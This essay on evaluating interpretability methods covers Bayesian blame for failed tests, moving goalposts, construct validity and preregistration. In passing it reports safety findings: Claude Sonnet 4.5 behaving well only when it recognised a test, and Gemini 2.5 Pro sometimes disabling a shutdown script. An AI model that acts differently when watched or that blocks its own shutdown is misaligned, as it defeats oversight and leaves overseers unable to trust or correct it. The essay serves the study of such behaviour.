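Strevens (2012) shows in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory* that a failure generally lowers confidence more in the less credible hypothesis. If the researcher had started 90 per cent sure of A and 50 per cent sure of B, a failure would lower A only to 85 per cent but B to 23 per cent. Gershman stresses that blaming B more is not necessarily motivated reasoning, since it follows from Bayes' rule when someone has a strong prior belief. But the conclusion is only as well supported as that prior belief, and a researcher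 who was overconfident in A will blame B too readily.

The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier made this kind of defence twice. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, he blamed the assumption that no planet lay beyond Uranus, and astronomers then found Neptune. When Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory, he proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but it does not exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit. *Evidence and Elimination* (Costa, 2025) uses the two cases to argue that scientists reject a theory when a rival makes the evidence much more probable, not just because a prediction has failed.

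Le Verrier's confidence in Newton was reasonable both times, so it could not show which defence was right. Researchers can learn more by testing the extra assumption separately, as *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) also points out. In the example with B at 50 per cent, A is at 48 per cent after the failure. If a separate experiment then shows that B is true, A falls to 25 per cent. If it shows that B is false, A returns to 60 per cent, because the failure is then not evidence for or against A. For sparse autoencoders, one such experiment would compare a perfect autoencoder with a linear probe on artificial activations.

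### Doubts from before the test

A defender who says after a failure that B was always doubtful is in effect choosing the calculation that leaves A at 56 per cent instead of 48. That is fair if B's probability was 20 per cent before the test. If it was 50 per cent, the defender is counting the same evidence twice, first to lower the probability of B and then, through that lower probability, to excuse the failure. Even restarting the calculation with B at 35 per cent, its probability after the failure, would wrongly put A at 52 per cent.

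It therefore matters whether anyone recorded the doubt beforehand. In his reply to Nanda about probing, for example, Marks mainly doubted B, but Smith and colleagues had predicted that probes using a few latents would generalise better, so they must have thought B fairly likely. In *The need to consider auxiliary assumptions in preregistration practices*, St Quinton and Trafimow (2025) recommend that psychologists record such assumptions with their predictions before collecting data. They add that a false assumption can also produce a misleading success.

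An argument against B can be good even if someone first thinks of it after the test. It should lower confidence in B as much as it would have if the method had passed, and it may also undermine earlier evidence for the method. Strevens points out that a theory and its extra assumptions rarely stay independent, because scientists have used those assumptions in past tests of the theory.

Suppose an autoencoder had already passed a test that relied on B, and this raised the probability of A from 60 to 87 per cent. If its defenders later give up B to excuse a failure, they also lose the earlier pass as evidence, and the probability of A returns to 60 per cent.

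### When several tests fail

If failures are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Earp and Trafimow imagine a researcher's admirer who starts with odds of 50 to 1 that the researcher's finding is true, a probability of about 98 per cent. Ten other teams fail to reproduce it, with likelihood ratios between 0.5 and 0.8. None of the failures is decisive, but together they lower the odds to 0.54 to 1, a probability of about 35 per cent.

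Many failures together can therefore lower confidence considerably, even if each counts for as little as the defender claims. With a ratio of 0.8/0.9, nine independent failures would lower confidence from 50 to 26 per cent, about as far as one failure does on the researcher's original figures.

Failures count for less if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption. The table continues the example with A at 60 per cent and B at 50 per cent. In one column, every test relies on B. In the other, each test relies on a different assumption, and each assumption independently has a 50 per cent chance of being true.

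| Number of failures | Probability of A, same assumption (%) | Probability of A, different assumptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 |
| 2 | 44 | 36 |
| 5 | 43 | 11 |

If every test relies on the same assumption, the probability of A never falls below about 43 per cent, however many tests the method fails. Repeated failures can make it nearly certain that A and B are not both true, but they cannot show which one is false. If each test relies on a different assumption, a defender of A has to suppose that all of those assumptions happened to be false, which becomes less plausible with each failure.

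Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, prove a similar result for successes. In their model, two positive reports always support a hypothesis more strongly if the sources' reliability is independent than if both could be unreliable for the same reason. But they find that testing two different consequences of a hypothesis does not always support it more than testing one consequence twice, so they regard variety as a rule of thumb with exceptions.

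Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 classification tasks, but these should not count as 113 separate failures, because they built the autoencoder probes in much the same way each time, mostly from autoencoders for one model. The variety of tasks makes it unlikely that one badly chosen task explains the result, but it does not address doubts about the whole approach.

Smith and colleagues tested an ordinary probe on an autoencoder's reconstruction. That test provides more evidence, because it did not rely on the assumption that a few latents generalise better.

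### Are the probabilities just made up?

One objection is that nobody knows these probabilities. The failure rate for bad methods is especially hard to estimate, because "bad" covers everything from a random autoencoder to one that finds nearly all the right features. A defender and a critic could each choose figures that suit them.

Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, argues more broadly that the Bayesian approach does not help settle which hypothesis is to blame. Strevens partly agrees, writing that the standard Bayesian answer "sounds more like a redescription of the problem", because without further assumptions it allows almost any division of blame.

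This is a good reason not to treat 48 per cent, or any other figure above, as a finding. But whatever the figures are, a pass can count in a method's favour only if a failure counts against it. If good methods are less likely to fail than bad ones, a failure must lower confidence in a method and a pass must raise it. If good and bad methods are equally likely to fail, neither result is evidence about the method.

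Writing down figures also shows where two people disagree, and researchers can sometimes measure the quantity they disagree about. For example, Chanin's test of a perfect autoencoder gave evidence about how badly a good autoencoder can score, and tests of partly random autoencoders give evidence about how well a bad one can score.

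## What separates a warranted change of metric from moving the goalposts?

A change of metric is warranted if the reasons for it would have been just as good had the method passed. Six checks help to tell whether they would:

1. Someone raised the objection before the result, or it follows from the method's original aim.
2. There is evidence that the old metric fails to track that aim.
3. The method could fail on the new metric.
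4. The new test includes strong baselines.
5. Defenders rescore the method's earlier successes with the new metric.
6. They name any claim they have given up.

No single check can distinguish a warranted change of metric from an excuse, because a sound objection can fail one check and an excuse can pass several. The most important checks are whether there is evidence that the old metric is flawed and whether the method could really fail on the new one, since neither requires guessing anyone's motives. Researchers can avoid much of the argument by choosing the metric before the test, although a young field that fixes its metrics early may get stuck with bad ones.

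### Valid for what?

Psychologists met this problem long before AI researchers did, because they measure traits that nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how to check a test when no other measure is good enough to check it against. A theory of the trait predicts how the scores should behave. If a questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety, for example, high scorers should sweat more when told they have failed an exam, but the scores should have little to do with social class. Each successful prediction makes the interpretation of the scores more credible. Someone whose predictions keep failing "cannot maintain his claim in the face of recurrent negative results", and inventing explanations for the failures does not validate the test.

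Replacing touch with thermometers as the measure of temperature was a clearly warranted change of metric. Thermometers agreed with touch well enough to be taken seriously, but they were more consistent. Different observers got the same reading, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same temperature. Later, a theory of heat explained why mercury expands. When touch and a thermometer disagree today, we trust the thermometer, and none of our reasons for doing so involve rescuing a failed prediction.

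Messick (1987) treated construct validity as the only type of validity and held that it needs several lines of evidence. His 1989 definition, as quoted in a National Assessment Governing Board presentation, makes validity a judgement about "inferences and actions based on test scores". Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, likewise argued that people validate a proposed interpretation or use of a score, not the test itself, and that more ambitious claims need more support. A critic who calls a metric wrong therefore also needs to say which interpretation or use it is wrong for.

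*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought these ideas into machine learning. One of its examples is COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developer defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, but police can arrest innocent people and miss guilty ones. The paper also argues that many disputes about how to measure fairness are really disputes about what fairness means. Similarly, an objection to an interpretability metric can be an unstated change of aim. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that construct validity still gets limited attention in AI evaluation.

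### When did the objection first appear?

People who know that a method has failed a test look for faults in the test, and most tests have some. They seldom look as hard at a test the method passed. An objection is free of this bias if someone wrote it down before the result was known, or if it follows from the method's aim as its supporters first stated it.

A tool's makers might promise that it will help auditors find hidden flaws in language models. If a critic then shows that it predicts the models' answers badly, the makers can fairly reply that they never promised predictions. But if their launch paper had promised predictions, objecting to the test would be moving the goalposts.

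A sound objection may occur to people only after something goes wrong, so its timing can be misleading. Jacobs and Wallach describe a British benefits system that calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages received in a one-month period. A person paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. A claimant might notice the fault only after losing the money, but the objection would be as sound as if someone had raised it when the system was designed.

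The same is true of mislabelled test data that researchers find while investigating a bad score. They can reduce the bias by checking the data behind the method's successes equally carefully, or by asking someone who does not know the scores to do it. An objection made in advance can also carry little weight if the person making it criticises every metric, because they will then have an excuse for any result.

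### Does the old metric fail to track the aim?

One way to test whether a change of metric is warranted is to change the thing the current metric should measure and see whether the score changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with language models that judge whether scientific claims go beyond the evidence. A good judge should keep its verdict when an edit affects only the style, and change it when an edit makes the claim go beyond the evidence. The paper compared seven judges at settings where each kept its verdict at least 90 per cent of the time after edits that should not matter. The judges kept 94.5 per cent of those verdicts but changed only 31.9 per cent of the verdicts they should have changed. Testing only for consistency would have missed this problem, because a judge that never changes its verdict would pass.

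Nanda and colleagues describe a case where researchers had good reason to distrust a favourable test result. Anthropic's tests found that the rate of misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fallen to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. When researchers edited its activations to make it less aware of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. This is strong evidence that the original score partly measured whether the model recognised the test. It is not conclusive, because researchers have to rule out that side effects of the edit made the model behave worse.

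To blame a method's bad score on the metric, its defenders need to show that a method that works can also score badly. Suppose a tool highlights the words a text classifier relied on, and is scored by how closely its choices match words that people picked out. Its defenders could build a classifier that uses only punctuation. A tool that worked perfectly would then highlight only punctuation and score zero, because people picked out words.

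The example proves that the metric can fail, but it may still be misleading because few classifiers rely only on punctuation. For ordinary classifiers, the words people choose might be a reasonable guide. The defenders would need to show that the problem is common enough to explain the bad score. Nor is a metric necessarily sound because nobody has produced such an example, since researchers may be unable to construct one when they have no method they know to be correct.

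### Could the method fail on the new metric?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that scientific statements must be falsifiable. He held that scientists may rescue a theory from a failed prediction by adding an assumption only if the assumption makes the theory easier to test. Le Verrier's unseen planets both satisfied this rule, because he told astronomers where to look. They found Neptune but not Vulcan, so an assumption can be a legitimate defence and still be false.

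For metrics, the rule requires defenders of a method to say what score would count against it. If the makers of the auditing tool respond to a failure by saying that its real value is to deepen researchers' understanding, no result could prove them wrong. They could instead make a claim that an experiment could disprove, such as that researchers who spend an hour with the tool will predict a model's mistakes better than researchers who do not.

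In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) show how to turn a vague claim into a testable one, using the example of neurons that respond selectively to one feature, such as curves in an image.

| Strength | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | Nothing, because "foundation" is too vague |
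| Weak | If selectivity matters, networks should contain selective neurons | Finding none, though finding some would show little |
| Average | If networks need selective neurons, removing them should lower accuracy | Accuracy stays the same |
| Strong | Removing neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, and the most selective neurons should matter most | Accuracy on round objects stays the same, or the loss is unrelated to selectivity |

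The strong version also includes a rival prediction. If networks represent curves mainly through combinations of neurons, removing such a combination should do more damage than removing single neurons. Either result would count against one of the two accounts.

Claims based on causal interventions look more testable, but Lee and colleagues argue that many still fall short. Editing a feature may affect several behaviours at once, or work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several features may also seem to control the same behaviour. A defender can then blame almost any failed edit on the choice of feature or input. Lee and colleagues want each claim to specify a stable feature, the effects of changing it, and what would count as failure.

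It can be unfair to demand a testable metric for a new idea. Cronbach and Meehl accepted that a concept stays vague until researchers learn more about how it relates to other things, and that psychologists had to work with half-explicit theories in the meantime. So vagueness is a poor reason to abandon a line of research. But supporters of a method cannot claim that it has succeeded until they can say what would count as failure.

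### Does the new test include strong baselines?

A method can do well on a new metric because almost anything would. Leavitt and Morcos discuss saliency maps, heatmaps meant to show which parts of an image a network relied on. Researchers replaced a network's learned parameters with random ones and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same map. The maps often resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without using any information about the network. The maps looked convincing because people find outlines meaningful.

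Suppose the makers of the auditing tool now measure how many planted flaws auditors find with its help. They find seven out of ten, but a second group, who only read the model's answers, finds eight, so the first result is less impressive than it seems on its own.

Nanda and colleagues recommend trying the simplest methods first. In one of their studies, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was working through maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. Once the prompt made clear that the shutdown came first, the model always complied. Reaching the same conclusion with an interpretability tool would not have shown that the tool was needed.

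A baseline may depend on information that researchers will not always have. For example, reading a model's reasoning works only while the model writes it out and the text reflects what the model is doing. An interpretability tool that loses to this baseline today could therefore still be worth developing. Its defenders can test that argument now by comparing auditors with and without the tool while hiding the written reasoning from both groups.

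### What happens to the earlier successes?

Anyone who rejects a metric after a failure should also reconsider the successes that relied on it. Say a method passed four tests and failed one, all on the same metric. Its defenders rescore only the failed test on a new metric, find that the method passes, and report five successes out of five. A critic then rescores the other four tests, and two become failures. The method's record on the new metric is three out of five, down from four out of five on the old one.

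Rescoring also shows whether the new metric still has the support that made it credible. Cronbach and Meehl point out that early intelligence tests were first accepted partly because their results agreed with teachers' judgements. Psychologists later trusted the tests over teachers in individual cases, but they could not have dismissed teachers' judgements altogether without losing part of the original reason to trust the tests.

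This check can be too strict if the earlier successes supported a different claim. On Kane's view, a metric can be valid for one use and invalid for another. Researchers who decide that accuracy is the wrong way to choose a steering direction do not have to withdraw results about using the same probe as a monitor. Rescoring is sometimes impossible because nobody kept the model or the data. The defenders should then treat the old successes as uncertain instead of assuming that the new metric would confirm them.

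### Which claim have the defenders given up?

Suppose a tool's makers announce that it will list every concept a model uses. After it fails a test of completeness, they say instead that it finds interesting concepts, and it does well on a test of that. The smaller claim may be true and useful. But unless the makers withdraw the original claim, people who remember it may think the second test supports it.

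Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, calls this kind of mistake "standing substitution", where a system passes a limited evaluation and people treat the result as proof of something much stronger without new evidence. Jing is writing about AI-generated scholarship, but the remedy also suits interpretability. An evaluation should come with a statement of what it covers, which conclusions a pass would permit and what would count as failure.

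Naming the claim also shows when two sides are arguing about different things. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault, while another includes hostility that people keep hidden. The same evidence could convince one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it doesn't, so more data would not settle their disagreement.

Defenders of a method shouldn't have to concede something every time they dispute a metric, though. If half the labels in a test were wrong, its result is weak evidence about the method, and the defenders can correct the labels and keep their original claim. Admitting a retreat also doesn't always justify it. A team could openly withdraw one claim after another, and each withdrawal could seem reasonable on its own, until the remaining claim is too modest to interest anybody.

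### Choosing the metric in advance

Preregistration means recording a prediction and the plan for testing it before seeing the results. Chen and colleagues preregistered part of their study of AI judges, including how closely human annotators had to agree on what an edit had changed. Earlier researchers had treated overclaiming as a single fault. Chen and colleagues doubted this and distinguished claims that cover too many situations from claims that sound too certain. They stated what result would refute the older view and said that finding no difference between the two kinds of claim would support it. All seven judges were better at noticing excessive breadth than excessive certainty.

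AI companies have a different reason to move the goalposts. A company whose model does alarmingly well on a test of dangerous abilities may be tempted to decide that the test was too easy. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Under the standard, developers should state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and whether they had registered that interpretation publicly or with a credible third party.

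In one illustration, a developer tells British and American government institutes beforehand that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold, one of which is that the model improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. Under the standard, developers can change their interpretation later, because new factors may come to light, but they must acknowledge the change. This is a sensible way to handle sound objections that arrive late, since readers can compare the original plan with the revision, although preregistration doesn't make a bad metric good.

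A stricter approach is for critics and defenders to design the test together, which psychologists call adversarial collaboration. Before running it, a critic and a defender of a lie detector might agree on the kinds of lies to test, the baselines and the score that would change each person's mind. Because the defender had the chance to reject an unfair test, they cannot easily dismiss the result of the one they accepted. The agreement binds only the people who made it, though, and they may share a mistaken assumption.

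In Nanda and colleagues' pragmatic programme, researchers choose the metric when they plan their research. They start with a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. They then choose a proxy task on current models, such as suppressing that behaviour in one of them. A proxy task is good enough if success would make the researchers more confident that they had moved towards the goal. They should also ask whether failure would make them less confident.

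Their programme allows the metric to change. A lie detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but still miss strategic deception. Researchers should therefore keep looking for such gaps and replace a task that no longer tracks the goal. Because the goal usually stays the same, outsiders can judge whether a new task serves it better.

The rules are looser for exploratory work. Nanda and colleagues suggest setting a time limit, with two weeks as their own target, and then finding a task that validates whatever the researchers have discovered, though they accept that the task may be chosen to fit the discovery. This is a reasonable guard against endless exploration, but success on such a task is weaker evidence, because the researchers could keep looking until they found one on which their idea worked. Lindsey's team at Anthropic also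 relies on curiosity first and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check.

### Can a field settle its metrics too early?

A young field may know too little to choose its metrics well, and a shared benchmark can direct years of work towards the wrong thing. If physicists had committed to touch as the standard for temperature, they would have counted every disagreement between the two against the thermometer.

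Nanda and colleagues think something like this happened in their own research. They regret judging sparse autoencoders by reconstruction error for much of 2024, because they could not say how low the error had to be or what a lower error would let anyone do. They believe they would have learned faster from practical tasks.

Practical tasks may have the same problem. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls the programme "quietly broken" and objects to judging interpretability by a chosen downstream metric. A commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, so a field that funds only work with a foreseeable use may miss its most important discoveries. Nanda and colleagues conceded that this might be true and that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but they thought too many in the field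 were already doing so. Their reply addresses the balance of research and does not answer the objection about missed discoveries.

In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) consider the related argument that interpretability might advance through trial and error, as deep learning did long before anyone had a good theory of it. They reply that deep learning researchers could see their predictions improving, whereas explainability has no equally clear sign of progress. They used a language model to survey 617 papers from three leading conferences and found that 77 per cent proposed a new method, while only 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve.

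The lack of a clear measure is a good reason to work on metrics, but also a reason to doubt that anyone could pick the right one now. Moshkovitz and colleagues allow for this doubt by proposing to treat each metric as a hypothesis. Before rewarding explanations for being stable or sparse, for example, researchers would have to show that those properties help people with a particular task.

Settling on a metric too early is a danger mainly when a whole field adopts it as a standard. Preregistration fixes the metric for only one experiment, and the researchers can choose a better one for the next. They can also report scores on both metrics for a while, so that readers can see where the two disagree and investigate which is wrong.
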